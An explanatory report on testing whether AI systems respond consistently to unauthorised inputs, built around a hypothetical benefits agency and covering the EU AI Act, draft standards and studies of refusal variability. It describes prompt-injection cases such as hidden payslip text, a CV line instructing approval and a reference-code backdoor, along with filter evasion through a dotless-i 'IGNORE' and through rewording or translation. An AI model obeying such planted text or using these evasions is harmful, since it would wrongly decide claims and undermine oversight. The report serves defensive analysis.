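# How AI systems can respond consistently to unauthorised inputs, and how this is tested

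## What unauthorised inputs are, and what a consistent response means

An AI system takes in material from people and machines, including typed questions, files, images, database records and, during training, the data its model learns from. Only some of the people behind this material have any right to direct the system. An unauthorised input is one that someone uses to try to direct or alter the system without that right, whether it is the input's source, content or purpose that lacks permission. Examples include a command hidden in an uploaded letter, an image altered to make software misread it, and a batch of false records slipped into training data. Operators want a consistent response, which means that the system responds as they have specified for that class of input every time, whatever the wording, language, channel or version of the system.

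### A benefits system and the people around it

A public agency that pays housing and sickness benefits might use an AI system to prepare its decisions. The system is built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The agency's developers write the model's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. Caseworkers sign in and may ask for summaries, checks and draft decisions on their own cases. Nobody else may give the system instructions. Applicants supply facts by filling in a form and uploading payslips, tenancy agreements, doctors' letters and photographs of identity papers. The system reads all of this, looks up rules in the agency's guidance library, queries an outside service that confirms employment, and drafts a decision for a caseworker to sign. It can also write to the case database, where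 an entry may start or stop a payment.

An input to this system can lack authority in three ways. The sender may have no right to use the system, as when a stranger signs in with a stolen password. The sender may have access but overstep it, as when a caseworker types that the savings limit does not apply to her cousin's claim. Or the input may come from someone who never uses the system, as when a letting agent hides instructions in a tenancy agreement, the tenant uploads it in good faith, and the system reads it. Passwords and permissions keep strangers out unless they have stolen a working password. They do little to stop the caseworker, whose account is genuine, and nothing to stop the letting agent, who doesn't need an account.

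A forged payslip with a false salary is different because it deceives the agency just as it would deceive a clerk. The agency needs to catch it, but the forger is lying about his income without interfering with how the system works.

### The kinds of attack

Security standards classify attacks by how they work rather than by who lacked permission. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft that the European standards bodies released for comment in May 2026, distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the system crafted instructions at the moment of use to make it act against its intended use. For example, the intruder with the stolen password types that the agency has suspended the income check. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instructions in data that the system will process later,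 such as in white text on a payslip's white background.

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but makes the system behave very differently. An applicant might change a few pixels in a scanned payslip so that the software reads a monthly wage of 2,900 as 900, while a caseworker sees nothing odd. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a guide from a non-profit body for software security, distinguishes adversarial examples, which manipulate data, from prompt injections, which manipulate instructions. This distinction is less clear for images. OWASP describes pictures that look harmless but whose pixels an attacker has tuned to steer the model's replies, so that the altered data acts as an instruction.

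Standards bodies define data poisoning differently. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard already in force, counts malicious data introduced into training datasets. CEN-CENELEC also counts tampering with data that the system retrieves while in use. The wider definition suits the agency better, because planting fake past decisions in the training records and editing a page of the guidance library both change how the system handles later claims. The American standards institute NIST (2025) describes a variant called a backdoor, which requires the attacker to act during both training and use. For example, the attacker plants training records in which every claim with a certain reference code was approved, then submits a claim with that code.

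In a confidentiality attack, someone uses the system's answers to extract information about its training data, its model or its system prompt. NIST classes these attacks as "privacy" attacks, the usual term in machine-learning research. For example, someone might ask the benefits system a series of questions to learn whether a neighbour's medical file was in its training data. Each question can look innocent, and the sender may have permission to use the system, but not for this purpose.

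### One stream of text

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's prompt and outside data as a single string. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents this as *F*(*p*‖*d*), where *F* is the model, *p* is the prompt, *d* is the data, and ‖ means that the second text follows the first. In the agency's case, *p* contains the instruction to assess the claim under current rules and *d* contains the payslip. Nothing prevents the author of *d* from adding sentences that look like *p*.

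Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a field meant for a surname, and a poorly written program pastes it into its query. Parameterised queries fixed this. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the surname, and the database engine fixes the query's structure before inserting the surname, so it treats whatever was typed as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference between SQL injection and prompt injection to grammar, because SQL's grammar lets a parser tell commands from values and natural language has no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further and argues that inside a model there is no data or instruction,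 only a next token to predict. In one of his examples, which would fit the agency almost unchanged, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview.

Developers do mark the parts of the stream, using delimiters to set the payslip off from the instructions and role tags to label text as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such markings as useful engineering that falls short of a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers some evidence about why. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages that differed only in their tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of a tag. They then applied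 the probes to a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when every passage was tagged as user text. The probes' readings depended on the style of the passages and hardly at all on the tags. That case study used one small open model, though the team found the same pattern in others. For the agency, this means that a model may give a sentence on a payslip the same authority as a caseworker's instructions if it sounds like a caseworker wrote it.

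Whether better training could ever close the gap completely is a theoretical question, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, answer no. Part of their argument runs as follows. Suppose an ideal observer sees one internal representation and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, the two being equally likely. The lowest error the observer can achieve is

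½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for two identical distributions to 1 for two that never overlap. The error reaches zero only if there is no overlap at all. At the model's entrance overlap is certain, because the word "approve" maps to the same vector in the system prompt as in a payslip. Deeper in the model, where context has changed the vectors, the authors assume the overlap and do not derive it, so the result is less secure just where most of the computation happens. It is also a result about perfection. A model may still resist most injections, and the theorem does not cover systems in which a separate program decides what the model may do.

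David C reaches a compatible view through a more practical argument. He compares the model to a confused deputy, the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. The benefits system fits this description because it can write to the case database and reads letters from people who cannot. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so he thinks designers should limit the damage that confusion can do.

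### Four senses of consistency

If a model cannot be relied on to distinguish instructions from facts, its response to unauthorised inputs needs to be measured, and "consistent" needs to be defined, because the word has at least four senses.

The simplest kind of consistency is repeatability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions, to produce similar results under identical conditions. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same payslip can lead to a warning in one run and an approval in the next. The paper also separates the outcome from the steps that led to it. Two runs may both end in a refusal even though one opened six unrelated case files first, which an auditor would want to know.

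Attackers rarely send the same text twice, however, so a system also has to treat equivalent inputs alike. Pant and colleagues give this a formal statement, which they call Semantic-Faithful Control. Let *s* be the trusted instructions, *u* and *u′* two untrusted inputs with the same meaning for the task, and *Y* the model's probabilities over its possible actions. The requirement is

*u* ≡ *u′* ⇒ Π *Y*(*s*‖*u*) = Π *Y*(*s*‖*u′*)

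where Π keeps only the outputs that exercise control: whether to refuse, whether to permit the use of a tool, where to route a request, whether to write to memory. The reply may use different words, but the decision must be the same. A hidden instruction in Polish should meet the same fate as its English original. Since the condition compares probabilities, a model that refuses both versions half the time satisfies it, which is why this property cannot stand in for repetition. Filters around the model can break it too. OWASP warns that the accuracy of detection varies between languages, and gives a small example of how settings alone can cause a miss: software on a computer configured for Turkish may turn the capitals of IGNORE into lower case with a dotless ı, and a filter looking for "ignore" then finds nothing.

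Consistency across channels and components means that the response should not depend on how an input arrives. The same sentence can reach the benefits system through the keyboard, a PDF, a photograph or a reply from the employment service. Failures tend to start where one component accepts another's output without checking it. In one of OWASP's cases, an image-to-text model transcribes an instruction hidden in a picture, and the language model that receives the transcript treats it as trusted input.

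A system's responses can also change over time. If the agency's supplier replaces the model, a developer rewords the system prompt, or somebody adjusts a filter, a payslip that the system flagged in February may pass in May. ETSI therefore spreads its requirements over five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life.

### Why the specification comes first

A system can be consistent in all these senses and still do the wrong thing. Suppose the benefits system rejects every application in which it finds an instruction addressed to itself, on every try, in every language, through every channel, version after version. The tenant whose letting agent hid a line in her lease then loses her housing benefit over words she neither wrote nor saw. A system that obeyed the hidden line every time would be just as consistent. So the agency has to settle the right response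 before anyone measures how reliably the system gives it, and to put it in writing. OWASP recommends something similar for security monitoring: a documented response for each kind of detection, chosen by how certain the detection is, what type of threat it concerns and how much harm could follow. A short response specification for the benefits system might read:

| Class of input | Required response |
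|---|---|
| Anything from an account or connection without access | Reject it before it reaches the model. Record the attempt and alert the security team. |
| A signed-in caseworker's request that would override the benefit rules or reveal information closed to that caseworker | Refuse the request and name the rule. Continue with permitted work. Make no database entry on the strength of the request, and record it. |
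| An instruction to the system inside an uploaded document or a tool's reply | Do not act on it. Hold the draft decision and show the passage to a caseworker. Draw no conclusion against the applicant from its presence. |
| A document that someone appears to have altered so that software misreads it | Discard the values the software read. Draft nothing that depends on them until a caseworker has read the original. |
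| A change to training records or the guidance library that nobody approved | Take the material out of use. Restore the last known good state, a saved version that staff have verified. List the decisions made since the change for review. |

Each response is something an outsider can observe, such as a refusal, a hold or the absence of a database entry, so a tester can check it without interpreting the model's phrasing. The response in the row on uploaded documents is deliberately mild. Doctors do write "please approve this claim without delay" to caseworkers, and no rule will separate every such plea from a planted command. A mistaken hold delays an honest applicant by some days, whereas a mistaken rejection would deny her the benefit.

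The agency can check its system against the specification in three ways. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break the system's security within an agreed scope. It can show that a particular attack defeats the required response and what damage follows. A security audit can show whether the evidence supports the agency's claim that it meets its stated security requirements. An incident drill rehearses the response to an attack and can show whether staff, plans and systems work together in time.

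## What laws and standards require across the life cycle

The agency's response specification is an internal document, but in the European Union the system is also subject to law. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the body that develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and some fall on the deployer, the body that uses it. The agency is both, because its own developers built the system around an outside supplier's model. Standards bodies and supervisors have published more detailed requirements and advice, which bind the agency only if it adopts them or a contract imposes them.

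### Article 15 of the AI Act

The rules on attacks are in Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces in full. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". On a plain reading, that level must stay consistent, but the system need not respond to the same payslip in the same way on every run. The paragraph clearly covers stability over time. It covers repeatability and the equal treatment of equivalent wordings only if those count as part of robustness, which Article 15 does not define. If the benefits system obeyed one planted instruction in five in both February and May, it would have performed consistently in the literal sense, and the agency would have to defend that rate as "appropriate".

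Paragraph 4 covers accidental failures. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. The provider may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The agency's fail-safe plan could be for caseworkers to handle every claim by hand while the document filter is down.

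The same paragraph requires developers of systems that keep learning while in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become inputs to later operations, which the Act calls feedback loops. If the agency regularly retrained its model on signed decisions, a hidden line in one letting agent's standard lease could cause a series of wrongful approvals, and the next version of the model would learn from them to approve such leases.

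Attackers come in at paragraph 5. High-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five kinds of problem:

- data poisoning, which the paragraph limits to the training data
- model poisoning, meaning tampering with pre-trained components that go into training
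- inputs designed to make the model err, such as adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

Prompt injection does not appear by name. It fits best under inputs designed to make the model make a mistake, but this takes some interpretation, because a model that follows a hidden instruction has in one sense processed it correctly.

Under Article 15, providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. The article does not require an equivalent figure for resistance to attack. It therefore does not oblige the agency to publish, for example, an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal.

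### When the duties apply

Article 15 was due to apply to systems like the agency's from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, therefore shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

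At a conference of state IT officials, Andres Ojaver, a data-privacy consultant who teaches at Tallinn University of Technology, said the delay arose because the supporting infrastructure was not ready, member states were still setting up supervisory authorities, and the standards were late (Report, *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed*, 2026). He also cited the work of aligning the Act with existing law on data protection and network security. The agency still has obligations before December 2027, because those existing laws already apply to the personal files its system reads.

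### Duties on the makers of the most capable models

The Act places separate duties on the provider of the model inside the system. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), which attempts to translate the Act into technical tests, singles out that phrase. These duties began to apply in August 2025, more than two years before the agency's duties.

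The supplier's duties under Article 55 leave most of the work of handling unauthorised inputs to the agency. The required adversarial testing targets risks on the scale of a whole society or market, and a supplier can complete it without showing the model a payslip. The security duty covers theft of the model and its infrastructure, and tampering with them. A hidden instruction in a lease involves neither, so the duty does not cover it. If the agency buys a smaller model, Article 55 does not apply to the supplier.

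### The draft standard, prEN 18282

Article 15 specifies the results a provider must achieve but not the method. A provider may develop its own method and defend it to a supervisor, or follow a harmonised standard. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that once the EU's Official Journal has cited a standard, a provider that follows it can claim a presumption of conformity with the matching legal requirement. The legal duty remains, but the burden of evidence shifts because the provider can point to a shared method instead of defending its own. Publication by the standards bodies alone does not create this presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews the text and submits it for citation only if it reflects the law accurately.

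The candidate standard for cybersecurity is prEN 18282, the CEN-CENELEC draft of May 2026 that supplied some of the definitions in the previous section. Its stated purpose is to support Article 15(5). It covers only risks specific to AI and leaves conventional security, including that of the underlying computer systems, to other standards. If a stranger uses a stolen password to get into the benefits system, prEN 18282 therefore covers the instructions they type, but the stolen password is mostly a matter for the other standards.

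Under the draft, the provider determines the circumstances in which the system operates, identifies its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the whole process. The clause on measures covers the five problems in Article 15(5) separately, with a heading under each for every verb in the law: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. As the draft defines them, detection covers attempted attacks as well as successful ones, and a control limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time, for example by stopping it from spreading or recurring. The table applies the five verbs to one attack on the benefits system, in which someone edits a page of the guidance library so that it raises the savings limit. The table's illustrative examples do not come from the draft.

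| Kind of measure | What the agency might do about a falsified guidance page |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Let only two named editors change the library, and require each to approve the other's changes. |
| Detect | Compare the library every night with the last approved copy. |
| Respond | Stop drafting decisions that rely on the altered page, and alert the security team. |
| Resolve | Restore the approved page and review the decisions made since the change. |
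| Control | Require a second signature for large payments, so that a repeat of the attack does less damage. |

The clause covers threats to generative AI, including large language models, under a separate heading at the end, without the five subheadings. These threats take up at most about a page, whereas data poisoning alone takes up roughly two. Measures specific to generative models get the least space in the clause, even though prompt injection is the attack the agency has most reason to fear.

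The clause on testing covers general requirements, life-cycle triggers, types of test and acceptance criteria, in that order. The types of test have separate headings for resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and combined and red-team testing, in which a team plays the attacker. Adversarial testing has the most detail, with subheadings on choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about what the attacker knows. The attacker's knowledge matters to the agency because a letting agent who has seen the system prompt can write a better hidden instruction than one who is guessing. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's listing, offers the full draft from €149.80. The free sample ends partway through the definitions, so anyone who wants the wording of these clauses has to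 buy the draft.

Two principles in the standard's introduction limit the assurance it provides. The first states that no provider can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and offers no guarantee against all attacks. The second states that some techniques are immature or unavailable for some systems. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because the best defences against prompt injection change every few months, but it also means that two agencies could follow the same standard with quite different protections.

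The public enquiry on the draft closed in mid-July 2026, and no result was public by early December. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. The next step would usually be a formal vote, and the Lithuanian standards body's page for *prEN 18282* still lists one. However, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip the vote after a positive enquiry. The committee then addresses comments from the enquiry in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes that route, an objection raised in June 2026 will not change the first edition. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho,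 asked for more openness about how these standards are developed.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox dated 2 December 2026. The standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system, but not with Article 15. Its progress gives a rough idea of the timetable for prEN 18282. In late October 2025 the enquiry on EN 18286 was still a few weeks away, so it took about a year to go from enquiry to citation. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would reach the Official Journal around the middle of 2027, roughly half a year before the agency's duties begin. That would leave little time to redesign a system, so the agency has to start from the draft and from standards that are already complete.

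### ETSI's requirements, phase by phase

ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. It is voluntary for organisations, and following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. In the text, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. Several of the provisions that matter most for consistency use "should".

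In the design phase, provision 5.1.2-2 is the most relevant to this report. Developers and system operators "shall ensure" that systems withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure, whether or not anyone intended harm. Other design provisions limit what an attack can reach. The system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, so the agency would have to justify giving it write access to the case database. Developers must also manage the risk from unused functions. If applicants never send sound recordings, a model that accepts them gives an attacker an extra way in. Where the agency relies on a caseworker's signature as a safeguard, it must design and verify technical measures that make that oversight effective.

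Most of the provisions on incidents and testing fall under the development phase. Provision 5.2.2-5 requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain both an incident management plan and a recovery plan. Operators must also adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. However, the standard only recommends being able to restore a known good state. The agency could therefore comply by having a tested recovery plan, yet have no clean copy of its training records to restore if someone poisoned them.

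Section 5.2.5 requires a security assessment of every model, application and system before its developers release it, and further tests by the operator before deployment. It recommends using independent testers with relevant skills and checking that outputs do not give users "unintended influence over the system". For the agency, that would include a caseworker learning from the system's replies how to word a request that gets round the savings limit. Developers must document their data sources and publish cryptographic hashes of model components that they supply to others. A hash works as a digital fingerprint, so the agency can use it to confirm that the model it installed is the one its supplier released. Developers are advised, but not required, to log changes to the system prompt.

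During deployment, the operator must tell caseworkers about the system's limits and how it may fail. During maintenance, the standard requires logging the actions of the system and its users, and recommends analysing the logs for odd behaviour, including gradual changes that may point to poisoned data. ETSI also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. It is surprising that this is only a recommendation, since an update is when the system's response to the same input is most likely to change. A separate requirement to re-run evaluations on released models before using them partly closes this gap. At the end of the system's life, the organisation must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

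ETSI has published two companion documents to the standard. TR 104 128 is a guide with examples of how to implement its provisions, and TS 104 216 covers how to assess whether a system conforms to them.

### Spanish guidance on consistency and altered use

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a cybersecurity guide that interprets Article 15 for companies in more practical terms. The guide came out of a pilot scheme for high-risk systems and was revised on 10 December 2025. It has no legal force. One of its two running examples is a system that grants public aid automatically, so much of the guide applies directly to the benefits agency.

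Under the guide, consistency means keeping the level of protection uniform through seven phases, from conception to withdrawal. The provider has to adapt its measures as new threats appear, without letting that level drop. It should name the people who monitor security, give them a dashboard of indicators, set a minimum frequency for security audits, and automate security tests from the start of development. It also has to reapply all the applicable measures to every update. In the guide's other example, a system that records attendance at work, the provider scans each new release for vulnerabilities and repeats the scan whenever it adds training data. It also holds internal reviews every quarter and an external audit every year. An agency could copy this schedule, though it would test whether protection is still in place more than whether the system gives the same response each time.

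To protect a system against attempts to alter its use, the provider first lists the system's assets, such as data, models, tools and documents, and everyone who interacts with them. It then decides what each person may do with each asset and builds a threat model on the result. In the aid-granting example, a small company holds ten years of anonymised decisions to grant or refuse aid. Its staff each play several roles, so it records in an ordinary office file who can access which asset, then buys software to enforce the permissions. The public authority that uses the system should assign the roles to different people where its size allows, and arrange a replacement for anyone who covers a role alone.

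Inventories of this kind would stop a data scientist from altering training records without permission, but they would not stop the letting agent, who touches nothing on the asset list. The guide covers hostile inputs in a separate part, but its list of main threats, which includes poisoning and denial of service, omits prompt injection. AESIA warns that its catalogue is not exhaustive and refers readers to OWASP's lists, including the one for language models. An agency whose system is built on a language model should consult those lists, because the guide's own examples concern more traditional machine learning.

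### NIST's profile and control overlays

NIST, the US standards agency, issued a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework groups security outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. These overlap with the five verbs in Article 15(5), but they also cover who is accountable and what the organisation owns, which the EU AI Act leaves to other articles. The profile is also broader than Article 15 because it covers attacks that rely on AI and the use of AI for cyber defence, as well as the security of AI systems themselves.

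The profile helps an organisation decide what it wants to achieve, and the control overlays that NIST proposed in August 2025 help it choose the controls. Each overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and adapts them for a particular use. NIST planned separate overlays for several uses, including generative AI assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The benefits system would draw on the first two because it drafts text and can write to a database. Neither the profile nor the overlays bind European agencies. American federal law already requires federal agencies to apply controls from SP 800-53, so an overlay can carry more weight for them than for a private company. The Spanish guide cites SP 800-53 for several of its measures, so some of this material reaches Europe indirectly.

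### What "appropriate", "consistently" and "third party" mean

Critics of Article 15 object that its main terms are undefined, so a provider cannot know whether it complies. The clearest example is the word "appropriate". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act into a checklist for systems that sort job applicants, and asks which numerical thresholds correspond to appropriate levels of robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 gives no numbers. If one planted instruction in fifty gets through the agency's defences, its lawyers have no figure to compare with that result.

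Bisconti and Galisai argue that general standards cannot set numerical thresholds either. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis, so a single number for every sector would be meaningless. They propose that general standards specify the tests and the form of the evidence, and that profiles for individual sectors, including public administration, add the thresholds.

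The draft standard fits the first layer. It is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure achieves its goal, but the provider derives that goal from its own account of the circumstances and risks. The section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which is probably too short to set thresholds that suit recruitment, benefits and biometric systems alike. A supervisor could use the standard to reject an agency that had skipped a step or given no reasons, but would find it harder to reject one that had carefully justified a low threshold. The best protection against this is for the agency to base its threshold on the harm that one successful unauthorised input could cause, and to write it into the response specification before seeing any test results.

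The draft offers even less guidance on "consistently", because it addresses paragraph 5 and the word appears in paragraph 1. Its section on what should trigger testing during the life cycle should help with changes over time. An earlier list from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, included a separate draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), the portal's list for July 2026, assigns that number to a draft on transparency and includes no major draft with robustness in its title. The committee may have moved the subject elsewhere, but a provider would not find an obvious standard on consistent robustness in that list.

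Bisconti and Galisai offer a definition that could fill the gap. Because a model's outputs vary from run to run, they would require measured properties to remain stable under controlled variation, rather than require identical outputs. A laboratory would fix the software version and the random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) and take a baseline measurement. It would then vary the conditions as they vary in real use and report how far the results spread. For the agency, the measured property could be the share of planted instructions that lead to a hold. "Consistently" would then cover repeatability and rewording, which the text of paragraph 1 alone leaves in doubt.

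The dispute over "unauthorised third parties" affects the caseworker who tells the system to ignore the savings limit for her cousin. The letting agent and the stranger with the stolen password are plainly third parties. The caseworker has a genuine account and works for the deployer, so on an ordinary reading she is not a third party, and paragraph 5 would not cover her. AESIA rejects this reading. Its guide includes attacks by legitimate users who use the system for illicit purposes, and it extends the phrase to insiders who act outside their functions. That is a reasonable view of the law's purpose, since an insider can do as much damage as an outsider. But a court could read the phrase more narrowly, and the guide would not bind it.

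The draft standard's definitions leave it unclear whether the caseworker's request is covered. CEN-CENELEC defines an attack to include any attempt to "make unauthorized use of an asset", which describes the request. But it defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties", a phrase taken from the Act's preamble, which puts that coverage in doubt again. Paragraph 4 of Article 15 partly avoids this problem because it covers faults that arise from the system's interaction with people, without distinguishing insiders from outsiders. A draft approval that breaks the savings rule could count as such a fault whoever asked for it. This argument is plausible but untested. The agency's specification already requires the system to refuse the caseworker's request, and ETSI's provision on withstanding attacks and unexpected inputs supports that choice because it applies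 regardless of who sent the input.

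## Why the same attack gets different answers, and how to measure this

The agency can write a threshold into its response specification, but someone has to measure how often the system gives the required response. One trial isn't enough, because responses vary. Part of the variation comes from the way a language model chooses its words, part from small differences between inputs, and a little from the computers that run the model. Researchers have measured these effects mostly by testing whether models refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. The same causes should affect responses to planted instructions, though the rates may differ.

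### Random sampling

To produce each token, a model gives every candidate a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of drawing *i* is

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose the benefits system is choosing between "hold", with a score of 2, and "approve", with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, it writes "approve" about 12% of the time, and at 0.5, about 2% of the time. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the top-scoring token, so it should always write "hold".

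In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, running each request 20 times per model, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. Much of this variation was between refusal and partial help, and counting partial help as refusal reduced the average share from 24.9% to 11.4%. Over the five runs at temperature 0, 5% to 12% of requests received more than one label, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

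In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Larsen examined most closely, answers to requests about copyrighted text varied by far the most, while answers to requests about self-harm hardly varied. Models' answers seem to vary more when the line between acceptable and unacceptable is unclear. A doctor's "please approve this claim without delay" is probably one of these unclear cases for the benefits system.

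A low temperature reduces the variation, but a hidden line that works at temperature 0 will probably work nearly every time, and the letting agent can put it in every lease.

### Wording, language and format

Rewording an attack can change the response even when the meaning stays the same. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five models at temperature 0. Each request had five forms: the English original, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. No form was the most dangerous for every model, and where a form made a clear difference, it usually made the model safer. Yet between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original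 form and an unsafe one in at least one other. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 14.9% of the requests unsafely in their original form, and 27.8% unsafely in at least one of the five forms.

To check that this was not chance, the researchers repeated the original wording five times on two of the models. No request went from safe to unsafe. The method is more useful to the agency than the percentages, because three of the four rewordings relied on the same Chinese translation software and all five models were old by late 2026.

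The verdicts of filters around the model can also change with the language of the request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards, which are models that check an agent's next action before it happens. They translated only the user's request in 1,220 recorded steps, leaving the actions and the correct verdicts unchanged. As a baseline, they also made a trivial change to the spacing of the English request. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the share of verdicts that changed was 1.5 percentage points higher with French translation than with the spacing change, and 4.4 points higher with Amharic. With requests in Amharic, Nemotron Nano 9B missed 7.4 percentage points more of the attacks than in English, while the larger Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 5.0 points more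 of the harmless steps.

The strongest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave identical verdicts in all the languages and even when the researchers removed the request, so its consistency came from judging the action by the rest of the record. That works only when the right verdict doesn't depend on what the caseworker asked for. Both authors work for a security company, which may have an interest in finding weak guards, but they released all their verdicts for others to check.

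Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that rewording the request in English had much less effect than translating it. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhou and colleagues, probably because Zhou and colleagues reworded the attack itself rather than an innocent request that accompanied it.

Even the change in spacing had some effect. When a space was added at the end and double spaces were shortened, 12.7% of the verdicts from one guard, gpt-oss-120b, differed. Some of those would have differed on a rerun of the identical text, so 12.7% is an upper limit on the effect of the spacing.

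Format also includes how many jobs share a prompt. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) reports that models' refusals of a single harmful request weaken when several requests go into the same prompt, a common way to save money. If the agency checks leases one at a time in testing and ten at a time in use, its test results may be too favourable.

### Position and earlier steps

A planted instruction may be more effective on some pages of a long document, such as a tenancy agreement, than on others. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured how often text in a document could plant an attacker's content in an agent's stored memory. Attacks aimed at Kimi-K2.6's behaviour succeeded 6% of the time when the text was at the start of the document, 61% when it was a quarter of the way through and 3% when it was at the end. GPT-5.5 showed a similar but much weaker pattern, with success rates no higher than 8%.

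Other experiments found a different weak spot. In the code-review tests in *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a planted instruction succeeded 53% of the time at the front of the input and 87% at the end. With 100 cases per test, the uncertainty is at most about ten points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The worst position evidently depends on the model, the task and the attack, so a tester has to try several positions.

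What happened earlier in a task matters too. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often when the agent met the planted instruction at an early step. In about 60% of the steps in the guard experiment, the agent's earlier notes already restated the user's request in English. Translating the request changed TS-Guard's verdicts more often than the spacing baseline did, by 4.1 points on those steps and 2.4 points on the others. This may be because the guard reacts to a mismatch between the translated request and the English notes. Another guard, AgentDoG, showed the reverse pattern, with differences of 2.4 and 7.2 points, so a tester can't assume that a longer history makes a guard either more or less stable.

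### The computers that run the model

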